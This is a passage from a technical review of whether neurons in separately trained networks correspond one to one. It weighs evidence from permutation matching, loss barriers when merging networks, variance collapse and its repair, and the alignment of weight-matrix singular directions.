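The second experiment used iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training a network and deleting the smallest 20% of its remaining weights. This yields a mask that records which weights survive. Sharma and colleagues took the mask from network A, applied it to the reordered network B with its weights reset to an earlier state, and retrained B. B regained the accuracy of the full network even with only about 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, A's mask failed at every level of pruning. Pruning B's own smallest weights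 in a single step also worked, but only up to a lower level of pruning.

This is stronger evidence than a low barrier alone, because it involves no averaging. If the neurons are paired properly, knowing which connections are worth keeping in A helps predict which are worth keeping in B. The retraining limits the conclusion somewhat, because a mask that carries over between groups of similar neurons might let B recover even if individual neurons have no exact counterparts.

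### Two perfect networks that no permutation connects

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks to show that good solutions need not be connectable at all. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the square from −1 to 1, and the correct label is positive when x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons and predicts a positive label when its output is at least zero. On this square, their weights simplify to the following:

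| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 − x₁ and ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) | minus the sum |
| Network B | ReLU(x₁) and 1 + x₂ | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) | minus the sum |

Networks A and B compute exactly the same function, but A applies the threshold to x₂ in the first layer and to x₁ in the second, while B does the reverse.

Two layers of two neurons allow only four reorderings of B, so one can check them all. If B's first layer keeps its order, its incoming weights are the negatives of A's, and averaging cancels them. The merged network then outputs −1 everywhere and never predicts a positive label. Swapping the neurons in B's first layer instead makes the merged network output −ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it predicts a positive label wherever x₁ ≤ x₂, which is half of the square, when only a quarter should be positive. Reordering the second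 layer changes neither result, so the merged network misclassifies a quarter of the square in all four cases.

The example also shows that neurons can correspond across networks even when the barrier is high. In the second layer, the neurons of A and B respond identically and have identical outgoing weights, so they correspond by any standard. Some neurons in each first layer also have exact counterparts, but in the other network's second layer, so matching within layers cannot pair them. For example, ReLU(−x₂) appears in A's first layer and B's second.

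Ainsworth and colleagues argue that the same construction would fit inside larger networks, such as a ResNet in which some layers only pass their input along. They conclude that connectivity comes from the way training selects solutions, not from the architecture. The example does not contradict the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, since nobody claims that SGD finds these two networks.

### Why a failed search proves little

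Checking four permutations is enough to answer the question for those two networks, but Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" at realistic widths. Even an exhaustive search would not refute it, because the conjecture doesn't specify a minimum width and a defender could reply that the networks were too narrow.

Matching can miss a better permutation, as it did with the early checkpoints and with heavily pruned networks. When Sharma and colleagues ran weight matching on the pruned networks, it left a higher barrier than the permutation they had computed from the original, unpruned networks.

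Failure to find a low-loss match is still weak evidence against the conjecture. A failure of straight-through matching would be stronger evidence than a failure of weight matching, because straight-through matching searches directly for a low loss at the midpoint, while weight matching only minimises the distance between the two networks' weights.

### The training procedure

The details of training affect whether matched networks connect, as we would expect if connectivity depends on how training selects solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues list failures for plain MNIST networks trained by SGD with too low a learning rate (the size of each update), or by Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step for each weight, with too high a learning rate. But matching can succeed with either optimiser, since they found zero barrier between MNIST networks trained with Adam and between CIFAR-10 networks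 trained with SGD.

Stable training does not reliably predict whether matching works. Training is stable if copies with the same initial weights but different data orders end up linearly connected without any reordering of their neurons. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the successes reported by Ainsworth and colleagues involved stable networks. They then altered the training to separate stability from successful matching, and found stable networks that they could not align and unstable ones that they could.

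In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, Adam's successor and the standard optimiser for large networks, with Muon, a 2024 optimiser that makes the updates to each weight matrix closer to orthogonal. They trained small GPT-2 language models of about 30 million parameters on five text datasets, with five seeds each, and aligned pairs of models trained with the same optimiser, using rotations as well as permutations. Along the straight line between aligned models, the barrier in validation loss was 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Muon's barriers were a little lower on every dataset, but clearly above zero.

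Zhang and colleagues reduced all these barriers to 0.06 or less by replacing the straight line with two segments that meet at a third network, whose weights they trained for the purpose. A similar bent path connected an AdamW model to a Muon model with little rise in loss. These paths provide little evidence about whether neurons match, because training the third network can make up for a poor pairing.

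AdamW and Muon impose different limits on the size of the weights they converge to. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the layer is wide enough, all the zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limits form a connected set, though the connecting paths may be curved. For a layer of two neurons, they construct a dataset and settings for which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate regions, and any continuous path between the regions reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½. Reordering the neurons of a Muon solution does not remove this barrier, because the result is another Muon solution.

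The construction goes further than the hand-built networks of Ainsworth and colleagues because the limits that separate its solutions come from commonly used optimisers. It does not show that such separation is common in large networks. The 2026 results therefore still suggest that whether two networks connect depends on training, and add that they may fail to connect because they were trained with different optimisers.

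### Matching through a third network

If neurons have true counterparts across networks A, B and C, matching A to C and then C to B should give roughly the same pairs as matching A to B directly. If the matchings from A to C and from C to B each give 95% of the neurons their true partners, combining them will correctly pair at least 90% of the neurons in A with those in B.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with three networks. They matched A and B separately to C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and the reordered B. Reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them, so this barrier equals the one between A and a copy of B reordered by the composed matching from B through C to A. If matching through C paired the same neurons as matching A and B directly, the barrier would be the same as after direct matching.

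For both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the indirect loss barrier was much higher than the direct one, with both activation matching and weight matching. The two routes must have paired at least some neurons differently, and not only by swapping near-duplicates, since such swaps would hardly affect the loss.

Crisostomi matched network A to B, B to C, and C back to A, and found that the loop did not return all of A's neurons to their original positions. The distance between A and the returned copy did not show whether neurons had only swapped places with near-duplicates. He also interpolated between A and the copy, and found that they lay in different low-loss regions and that the networks in between had higher loss. The loop had therefore moved neurons to places where they did not fit. He adds that even with two networks, matching A to B and matching B to A need not give inverse permutations.

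However, the indirect barrier in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues shrank as the networks became wider, and they hypothesize that very wide networks would satisfy the strong reading of the conjecture, with one permutation per network. They also suggest that the matching algorithms may cause the remaining gap. This is plausible for weight matching, whose search can stop at a poor solution. Activation matching does find the most similar pairing in each layer, so it could cause the gap only if the pairing with the most similar activations is not the one with the lowest barrier.

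### Weight matching and straight-through matching with a third network

The way an algorithm pairs neurons affects how well those pairs carry over to networks it did not match directly. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, compared weight matching with straight-through matching, using a search based on Sinkhorn's algorithm for both. They matched networks B and C separately to A, then measured the barrier between B and C. The barrier was smaller with weight matching, and accuracy was more even across the whole region between the three networks.

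Ito and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. Weight matching aligns the main directions of the weight matrices, so two networks that it aligns with A also become partly aligned with each other. Straight-through matching requires only a low loss halfway between A and one other network, which does not involve a third network.

A pairing can therefore pass the merging test for one pair of networks and still fail to identify neuron roles that recur across seeds. This confirms that a low barrier is weaker evidence after straight-through matching than after weight matching. Weight matching does better on this test, but outperforming straight-through matching is a modest standard, since Sharma and colleagues found indirect barriers far above the direct ones.

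### Merging five networks or twenty

The more networks are averaged, the more the merged network depends on what they have in common. Suppose each aligned weight is the sum of a part common to all the networks and a part specific to one, and the specific parts are unrelated. Averaging N networks preserves the common part and shrinks the typical size of the specific part by a factor of √N. About 71% of the specific part remains with two networks and about 22% with twenty, so a merge of twenty can work only if the common part is nearly sufficient by itself.

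Crisostomi et al. used C²M³ to merge up to twenty plain networks on MNIST, and accuracy stayed above 98%. C²M³ matches every network's neurons to a common reference ordering, which guarantees that the matchings are consistent with one another but not that the merged network is accurate, so the high accuracy is some evidence that the matched neurons correspond.

Results were much worse on harder data. Merging five VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave 11% test accuracy, about chance for ten classes, and merging five ResNets gave 40%. Rescaling the merged networks' activations raised these figures to 62% and 69% without changing which neurons were matched, so much of the loss after averaging must have come from activations of the wrong size. With the same rescaling, the several-network method of Ainsworth and colleagues reached 57% and 50%. The consistent matchings therefore gave better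 merges, especially for the ResNets.

Width affects the loss barrier when merging three networks, as it does with two. When Crisostomi merged three ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared at 16 times the standard width.

He also tried a simpler way to keep matchings consistent, by matching all the networks to one of them. For five ResNet20s at four times the standard width, accuracy depended heavily on which network served as the reference, and was as low as 65% with one choice. The common ordering did as well as the best reference. If each neuron had a clear counterpart in every network, all five references would produce the same groups of neurons and therefore equally good merges. At this width, the matchings evidently depend on more than the roles that the networks share.

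### Whether the algorithms choose the same pairs

Agreement between algorithms would be good evidence that a pairing reflects something about the networks. It can be measured directly by counting the neurons to which two algorithms give the same partner. Two random permutations agree on only one neuron on average, however wide the layer, so even modest agreement would stand out. Ainsworth and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Ito and colleagues do not report this count in their main comparisons. They instead compare the methods by the merged networks produced or by properties of the weights.

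The distances in Ito and colleagues' experiments are indirect evidence on this question. Each row below averages five merges. VGG11 is four times its standard width, and ResNet20 is sixteen times its standard width. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing images. The barriers are measured at the midpoint and can be negative.

| | Barrier: weight matching | Barrier: straight-through | Distance: unmatched | Distance: weight matching | Distance: straight-through |
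|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 799.8 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 711.1 |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | −0.183 | −0.342 | 121.9 | 100.0 | 118.3 |
| Plain network, MNIST | −0.033 | −0.037 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 74.0 |

The two methods produced different distances, so they must have chosen different pairings, although we can't tell from this how many pairs they share. For the two convolutional networks, the weights were as far apart after straight-through matching as they had been in the arbitrary order left by training. The barriers were nevertheless similar to those from weight matching, and on CIFAR-10 the differences were within the variation between runs.

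At least in these wide networks, quite different pairings of neurons can give about equally low loss barriers. If two pairings match a neuron to different partners, at most one of those partners can be its unique counterpart, so a low barrier does not show that a pairing has found it. It is less clear what the result implies about how the neurons behave, because two neurons with dissimilar weights can still respond similarly to real inputs.

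### What the barrier can distinguish

Exact neuron-level correspondence would guarantee that averaging matched networks creates no loss barrier. Suppose that matched neurons in every hidden layer of two ReLU networks, A and B, give identical outputs on every input. Each layer of the merged network then receives the same input as the corresponding layers of A and B. When a neuron is active, A's weights and B's weights give the same positive value before the ReLU, and so does their average. When it is inactive, both give zero or less, and so does their average. The merged network therefore reproduces every hidden activation, and its output is the average of A's and B's outputs. Because the usual losses are convex in the output, its loss cannot exceed the average of theirs.

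A high barrier therefore rules out exact correspondence throughout the network under the pairing tested. Some layers may still correspond perfectly, as in the example constructed by Ainsworth and colleagues, or the matches may be close but imperfect, with errors that grow from layer to layer. The search may also have missed a better pairing.

A low barrier shows that the matched networks can be averaged with little increase in loss. Whether it shows anything more depends on how the neurons were paired and how well other pairings perform. The most informative cases are those where a method that never evaluates the merged network succeeds while other pairings fail. On ImageNet, for example, weight matching reached 51% accuracy while the single-pass method reached 1.38%, so the pairing found by weight matching must reflect something the two networks have in common.

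That common structure need not consist of individual neurons with the same role. The barrier is a single number for the whole network, so we can't tell from it which pairs are well matched, or whether other neurons compensated for bad matches. A permutation can also roughly align directions that two layers share, even when no neuron in one layer has a counterpart in the other. If this rough alignment is enough to keep the averaged network working, correspondence between layers produces the same low barrier as correspondence between individual neurons.

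## How similar matched neurons are

Unlike the loss barrier, correlations describe each matched pair of neurons separately. If two seeds produced the same neurons in a different order, most of these correlations would be close to 1. But Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), who matched image classifiers by correlating their activations, report in *REPAIR* that a matched pair typically correlates at about 0.4.

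They give this as a typical value and don't break it down by layer, architecture or width. In their calculations, it refers to preactivations, the weighted sums that neurons compute before the nonlinearity.

A correlation of 0.4 is weak for two neurons that supposedly have the same function. The best linear prediction of one neuron from the other accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of its variance. If a neuron matches one in a second network this weakly, and that one matches a neuron in a third network equally weakly, the first and third neurons may be uncorrelated.

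### The spread around the typical value

Individual pairs can be much better or worse matched than a typical value of 0.4 suggests. Li and colleagues found a wide spread when they trained four networks on ImageNet with an architecture close to AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, and compared the neurons' responses on the validation images. When they paired each first-layer neuron with its best match, allowing several neurons to share the same match, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The other convolutional layers also contained both close matches and neurons without a counterpart.

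For most neurons, especially those with high correlations, the free choice and the one-to-one assignment gave the same partner. Where they disagreed, the assigned partner was often a much worse match. One would expect this if some neurons have real counterparts and the assignment has to pair the rest anyway.

The similarity of matched neurons also depends on depth. In Li and colleagues' networks, the average matched correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer, lowest in the fourth, and somewhat higher again in the fifth. They also found groups of neurons that spanned the same low-dimensional space in two networks, although the individual neurons differed. Pairs drawn from such groups would correlate only moderately, even though the layers carried the same information.

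Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, plotted the mean correlation in each layer before and after matching. Matching raised the mean in every layer, and they concluded that matching pairs up "a subset of highly correlated features". The mean is not enough to establish that, because a layer where a few pairs match very well can have the same mean as one where all pairs match moderately. The spread in their plot shows variation across pairs of networks, not across neurons.

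For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Tatro and colleagues got the same permutation whether they computed it from 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 images, so the matching was not due to sampling noise. But matched neurons can be consistent across samples without being very similar. With enough data, for example, the method would reliably choose a neuron with a correlation of 0.42 over one with a correlation of 0.38.

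The first layer of a convolutional network allows a more direct check because its weights can be displayed as small images. Jordan and colleagues compared these images for two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. After matching, some filters looked nearly identical to their counterparts, while others had no close match.

### What averaging does to an imperfect pair

Averaging two imperfectly matched neurons produces a neuron whose activity varies less than either original's. Jordan and colleagues derive the size of this effect for the first hidden layer, where both networks receive the same input. Averaging the weights there also averages the preactivations, so if X₁ and X₂ are the preactivations of a matched pair, the merged neuron computes (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its variance is

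Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2 Cov(X₁, X₂)] / 4.

If both neurons have variance v and their correlation is ρ, this simplifies to

v(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two neurons preserves all their variance if they are perfectly correlated, 70% if their correlation is 0.4, and half if they are uncorrelated. The variance falls because the parts of the signal that the neurons don't share partly cancel.

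The next layer then receives a signal that varies too little, and averaging its own imperfectly matched neurons reduces the variation again. The constants added in each layer do not shrink in the same way, so they make up a growing share of each neuron's activity. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, about 3% would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues point out that this calculation is not rigorous beyond the first layer, but their measurements show the same trend, which they call variance collapse.

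Researchers measured how much merging reduces the variance of neurons' activations by adding up the variances of all the neurons in a layer and dividing the total by the average total for the two original networks. In a merged plain network of 35 layers, this ratio fell almost to zero by the last layers. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold. Each neuron in the last layers then responds in nearly the same way to every image, so the network can hardly distinguish between images.

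### Repairing the merged network

REPAIR restores the lost variation by rescaling the merged network's neurons:

1. Run training examples through the two original networks and record each neuron's mean and standard deviation.
2. Run about 5,000 training examples through the merged network, and rescale and shift each neuron until its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of the two originals' values.
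3. Fold these adjustments into the weights and constants, so that the architecture stays the same.

Jordan and colleagues also tried a shortcut that calculates each merged neuron's scaling factor from the correlation between the two matched neurons, without running the merged network. For two neurons with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. On MNIST, the shortcut let them merge plain networks of up to 27 layers with over 90% accuracy, while uncorrected merges fell below that level beyond six layers. The shortcut was not enough for ResNet50, which needed the full procedure.

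The table gives the test accuracy of merged networks before and after the full correction. The ResNet20s are eight times their standard width.

| Networks | Merged | Merged and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20 with BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20 with LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50 of double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

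For the standard ResNet50, the barrier in test error fell from 76 percentage points to 20. Jordan and colleagues report that it fell from 16 points to 1.5 for ResNet18, but the 16 points come from Singh and Jaggi, who used a different matching method. The uncorrected ResNet18 merge in the table was 29.5 points less accurate than the original networks, so rescaling alone recovered more than the quoted reduction suggests.

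The networks in the two ResNet20 rows normalise their activations differently. BatchNorm, the usual choice for ResNets, applies fixed statistics after training, so it passes a shrunken signal to the next layer. LayerNorm recomputes the scale for every input, which partly undoes the shrinkage. This difference explains why Singh and Jaggi could not merge standard ResNets without a large loss of accuracy, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues reported zero barriers between very wide ones. Jordan and colleagues found from the published code that Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm. The merged ResNet50 that reached 51% on ImageNet did use BatchNorm, but Ainsworth and colleagues had reset its statistics at Jordan and colleagues' suggestion.

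Two studies can therefore report very different barriers for equally well matched neurons, simply because their networks normalise activations differently.

### Why rescaling leaves the pairs unchanged

Rescaling changes only the merged network, not the original networks or the permutation, so a pair of neurons that correlated at 0.4 before the repair still correlates at 0.4 afterwards. The repaired ResNet18 comes within 1.5 points of the original networks, so a merge can succeed even if its matched neurons are typically that weakly correlated.

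This is less surprising because a merged neuron resembles each of its parents much more closely than the parents resemble each other. If the parents have equal variance and correlate at ρ, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.84 for ρ = 0.4 and 0.71 even for unrelated parents. Rescaling the average restores its size without changing these correlations.

Variance collapse also makes high barriers weaker evidence against correspondence. The merged ResNet50 performed very badly before the repair, but mostly because of the size of its activations, which two adjustments per neuron could correct.

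Jordan and colleagues increased the depth of VGG networks from 11 to 19 layers. The barrier between matched networks grew with depth before rescaling, but was small and roughly constant after it. If mismatches between neurons accumulated from layer to layer, the barrier should have grown with depth even after rescaling. Shrinking activations therefore seem to explain most of the effect of depth over this range.

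Jordan and colleagues found that good accuracy near the midpoint between two networks required matching neurons as well as rescaling.

### How far matching shortens the distance

The distance between two networks' weights is a second measure of similarity. If matched neurons were nearly identical, reordering network B's neurons should bring its weights close to A's. Ito and colleagues measured how much weight matching and activation matching reduced this distance. Like Jordan and colleagues, they corrected the BatchNorm statistics after merging.

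| | Distance reduction, weight matching | Distance reduction, activation matching |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| Plain network, MNIST | 20.3% | 15.4% |

These percentages can understate similarity, because distance falls slowly as similarity rises. Suppose the two lists of weights have equal magnitude and are uncorrelated before matching. If matching raises their cosine similarity to c, the distance is multiplied by √(1 − c), so halving it would take a similarity of 0.75. Under this assumption, the reductions from weight matching correspond to similarities of about 0.13 for the convolutional networks and 0.33 to 0.36 for the plain ones. Identical neurons would have a similarity of 1.

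In the VGG11 row, activation matching gave a slightly shorter average distance than weight matching did for the same networks, even though only weight matching is designed to minimize distance. The weight-matching search must therefore have missed better permutations for at least some pairs. The reductions are lower limits on what the best permutation could achieve, though there is no evidence that the best one would bring the networks close together.

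### The Taylor test

A small reduction in distance might still explain a low barrier if the networks ended up close enough for the loss between them to stay flat. Ito and colleagues tested this with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there.

Let β be the distance between A and the reordered B, and let μ be the direction from A to B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss at the two networks, and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives, which describe the curvature. If the networks are close, the barrier is approximately the largest value, over fractions λ between 0 and 1, of

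λ(1 − λ) { β μᵀ(g_A − g_B) + ½β² μᵀ[(1 − λ)H_A + λH_B]μ }.

Training drives the gradients towards zero. If they reach zero, the prediction at the midpoint is β²/8 times the average curvature along the line. By this formula, shortening the distance by 7% without changing the curvature would lower the barrier by only about 14%. Matching lowers barriers by far more, so the shorter distance cannot be the main reason they fall.

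Ito and colleagues compared the predicted barriers at the midpoint with the ones they observed after weight matching:

| | Predicted barrier | Observed barrier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Plain network, MNIST | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The predicted barriers are far too high except on MNIST, where the predicted and observed barriers are both close to zero. The loss curves upwards steeply near each network, which implies a large barrier, but it does not keep rising that way between them. The networks are too far apart for an approximation based on the curvature at each one to hold. Activation matching gave nearly the same result, with predicted barriers of 2.49 for VGG11 and 7.43 for ResNet20, compared with observed barriers of 0.08 and 0.19.

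This rules out the simplest explanation for a successful merge, that reordering turns B into a near-copy of A and averaging changes almost nothing. It does not show how differently the neurons behave, because the distance also includes differences in weights that hardly affect their responses.

### Whether the average hides well-matched neurons

The typical matched correlation of 0.4 is well above chance, which with 10,000 independent inputs would produce matched correlations of only a few hundredths. Someone who believes that neurons correspond across seeds could also argue that a typical value is weak evidence about the best pairs.

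*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) directly checks for chance matches, though not specifically in networks that differ only in their seeds. It counts "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons in two models that are each other's best match.

Shuffling one model's activations, which paired each neuron's responses with the wrong inputs, reduced the number of matches to roughly 20 to 100. Chance therefore explains few of the matches. But shuffling also destroys correlations that come from shared factors, so this control cannot rule out such factors as an explanation.

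Shared factors are the more serious problem for a correlation of 0.4. In Li and colleagues' first layer, even neurons without counterparts reached about 0.3. A typical pair at 0.4 may be only slightly better matched than those, though the networks and measurements differ.

The second point, about a well-matched minority, is harder to dismiss. Suppose 15% of the pairs in a layer correlate at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3. The mean is then about 0.4, the same as if every pair correlated at 0.4. Measuring variance collapse doesn't distinguish these cases either, because when neurons are equally variable, the total variance left in a merged first layer depends only on the mean correlation.

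The evidence suggests that some neurons match closely across seeds and others don't, at least in early layers. Li and colleagues found some correlations close to 1 and others much lower, and the ResNet50 filters showed the same contrast. A full histogram for each layer would show how large the well-matched group is, particularly if it were reported with each neuron's correlation with its second-best candidate.

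A low barrier does not show that neurons match in general, even if a sizeable group of them have true counterparts. In the example above, 85% of the merged neurons are averages of poorly matched pairs. If such a merge worked, the well-matched pairs might do most of the computation, or averaging the poorly matched pairs might do little harm. Intervening on the neurons is necessary to decide between these explanations.

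### Testing what matched neurons do

Correlations and weight distances do not measure what a neuron contributes to its network, and merging experiments do not test matched pairs one at a time. The closest evidence so far is a pruning experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which a pruning mask from one network worked in another after it was reordered. However, the mask covered the whole network, and the network was then retrained.

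Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, studied genetic algorithms, which create new networks by recombining two parents. They matched the parents' neurons and then averaged the parents' weights, so this is another merging experiment rather than an exchange of neurons. The resulting networks worked much better than those from unmatched parents. Uriot and Izzo also remark that many neurons have no clear counterpart.

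*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to the needed design. It pairs features of different multimodal language models one to one by the correlation of their activity, then uses a "matched ablation" to test whether the shared features matter for accuracy. It studies features that align with brain recordings, and its models differ in more than their seeds, but the same two steps would work for neurons in networks trained from different seeds.

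An exchange experiment would test neuron-level correspondence most directly:

1. Match the neurons of A and B on one set of inputs, and use new inputs for everything that follows.
2. Run A and B on the same input. Replace the activation of one neuron in A with its partner's, adjusted to the same mean and standard deviation, and let the rest of A finish the computation.
3. Record how much A's output changes, and repeat for every neuron.
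4. Compare the change with those from three substitutes: the neuron's own mean activation, its second-best match in B, and the best linear combination of all B's neurons.

This is a much harder test than averaging. The table gives the calculated mean squared error between a neuron's original activity and its activity after each intervention, as a share of the neuron's variance. The calculation assumes two neurons with equal variance and correlation ρ.

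| Change to the neuron in A | Error | At ρ = 0.4 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange it for its partner | 2(1 − ρ) | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Hold it at its mean | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average it with its partner | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At a correlation of 0.4, replacing a neuron with its partner distorts its activity more than deleting its signal. Averaging the two moves the neuron only halfway to its partner, so it causes a quarter of the error that replacement causes, whatever the correlation. Averaging a matched pair can therefore work even when replacing one neuron with the other does not.

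If neurons correspond one to one, the partner should do nearly as well as the original and beat the second-best match. If just the layers correspond, only the linear combination should do well. Deleting each matched neuron from its own network would also test whether the two play the same role. If they do, both deletions should affect the same outputs, for instance by lowering the scores of the same classes.

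Single neurons may have too little effect to measure, since other neurons can often compensate for a missing one. Exchanging neurons in groups, starting with the most strongly correlated pairs, would avoid this problem and also test for a well-matched minority. If such a minority accounts for most of A's accuracy, A should stay accurate when those neurons are exchanged for their matches, but lose accuracy when an equal number of poorly matched neurons replaces them. The comparison should include random groups with the same total variance, since exchanging a group could do little harm only because its neurons barely affect the output.

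## What matching aligns in the weight matrices

Matched neurons typically correlate at only about 0.4, and matching hardly brings two networks' weights closer together, yet averaging the matched networks often works. To explain this, Ito and colleagues examined the structure of each weight matrix and found that matching mainly aligns the parts with the largest effect on a typical input, while the rest stay almost unrelated.

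### A weight matrix as a list of directions

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as a sum:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, a pattern of activity across the layer below, and each u is an output direction, a pattern across the layer's own neurons. The singular value s measures how strongly the layer maps v to u, so an input of length 1 along v₁ produces an output of length s₁ along u₁. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The list runs from the largest s to the smallest.

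A layer of two neurons with incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), so this direction has strength 3. It leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged, so that direction has strength 1. Each direction involves both neurons.

If we average this layer with a copy whose neurons are in the opposite order, the wrong neurons are paired, and both merged neurons have weights (1.5, 1.5). The merged layer still maps the strong direction, (1, 1), to (3, 3), but it maps the weak direction, (1, −1), to (0, 0).

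Reordering neurons rearranges the entries of each u and v but doesn't change the strengths (the singular values), so no permutation could make two networks' weights equal if their strengths differed. To check whether strengths differ between seeds, Ito and colleagues trained ten networks in each setting, changing only the seed. The strengths were nearly the same in every hidden layer. In the output layer they differed by roughly a constant factor, which changes how confident a network is but not which class it chooses. The important differences between seeds are therefore in the directions u and v. The similar strengths are weak evidence that the networks learned the same thing, because large random matrices of the same size and scale also have nearly equal strengths.

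### Strong directions align first

Ito and colleagues prove that minimising the distance between two networks' weights is equivalent to maximising

Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P_ℓ uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P_ℓ₋₁ vⱼᴮ),

where the sum runs over all layers ℓ and all pairs of directions i and j. Each term is large when two directions agree in both their input and output patterns. The strengths act as weights. A pair of directions with strengths of 10 counts 100 times as much as a pair with strengths of 1, so weight matching gains most by aligning strong directions.

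To measure the alignment, they leave out the strengths and divide by the total number of directions:

R = Σ (uᵢᴬ · P_ℓ uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P_ℓ₋₁ vⱼᴮ) / Σ n_ℓ,

where n_ℓ is the number of directions in layer ℓ. This is the cosine similarity that the two networks' weights would have if every strength were 1. R equals 1 when all the directions coincide and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Ito and colleagues also calculated R for the strong directions alone, dropping those with less than 30% of the largest strength.

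Before matching, R was almost zero. Weight matching raised it to a clearly higher value for the strong directions than for all directions together, but even for the strong directions R reached only about 0.2 in the VGG11 and ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. If each strong direction in A has one counterpart in B, an R of 0.2 means the two are related but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.45 on both the input side and the output side, since R multiplies the two similarities.

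The merged network resembles the original networks more closely. After weight matching, R between the merged network and either original exceeded 0.8 for the strong directions of the plain networks. Matching made no difference to R when all directions were taken together.

If neurons corresponded exactly, R would equal 1 for weak directions as well as strong ones, and the measurements rule that out. The weak directions could reasonably be discounted if they are mostly left over from the random initial weights and have little effect on what a neuron does. Correspondence would then have to be judged by the neurons' responses, and the typical correlation between those is low.

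#### Aligning a direction without matching neurons

A permutation can align a strong direction in two layers even if no neuron has a counterpart. Suppose layers A and B each have one strong output direction with 512 entries, one per neuron, and all the entries are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The best permutation pairs neurons by the rank of their entries, so the largest entry in A lines up with the largest in B, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The aligned directions have a cosine similarity above 0.99, although the two layers' entries were unrelated.

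Sorting works this well only when there is one strong direction. With ten, each neuron has ten entries and no single ordering sorts them all, so the matches become approximate. In the earlier ten-factor example, the best of 512 candidates correlated at about 0.8. Permutations should therefore align layers more easily when they are wide and have few strong directions.

### Why the inputs matter

A layer's weights affect its output only through the inputs the layer receives. If two weight matrices differ only in how they treat patterns that never occur in the layer below, the two layers produce the same outputs.

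Ito and colleagues illustrate this with two 3 × 3 matrices that share their strongest direction but differ in the other two. The distance between the matrices is 1.236, about three-quarters of the size of either one. But they give the same output, to within rounding, for an input along the shared direction.

Ito and colleagues measured how much of each hidden layer's input lay along each input direction v, and found that the strong directions generally received the largest inputs. A layer's response along a direction is that direction's strength times the input along it, so the strong directions dominate the layer's output. Aligning them can make two layers' outputs similar even though most of the weights still disagree.

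This pattern appeared only in sufficiently wide networks. A standard-width ResNet50 trained on ImageNet shows what can happen without it:

| | Wide VGG11 and ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| R for strong directions | up to about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Reduction in weight distance | about 7% | 27% |
| Largest inputs along strong directions | generally | not reliably |
| Excess loss at the midpoint | 0.04 and 0.17 | 3.7 |

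By both measures of the weights, matching worked better for ResNet50 than for the other networks. But the merged ResNet50 classified only 40% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the original networks and 0.2% for a merge without matching. R between the merged and original networks was about 0.9 for the strong directions, so averaging preserved those directions.

Ito and colleagues suggest that the merge failed because the inputs did not reliably lie along the directions that matching had aligned. The evidence fits this explanation but does not rule out others. ResNet50 is also much deeper, so small errors can accumulate over more layers, and distinguishing a thousand classes may depend on weaker directions that are not needed to distinguish ten. Whatever the cause, aligning the strong directions is not enough for a successful merge.

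The analysis also treats one layer at a time. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why a single-layer analysis explains multilayer networks as well as it does.

### Width and training settings

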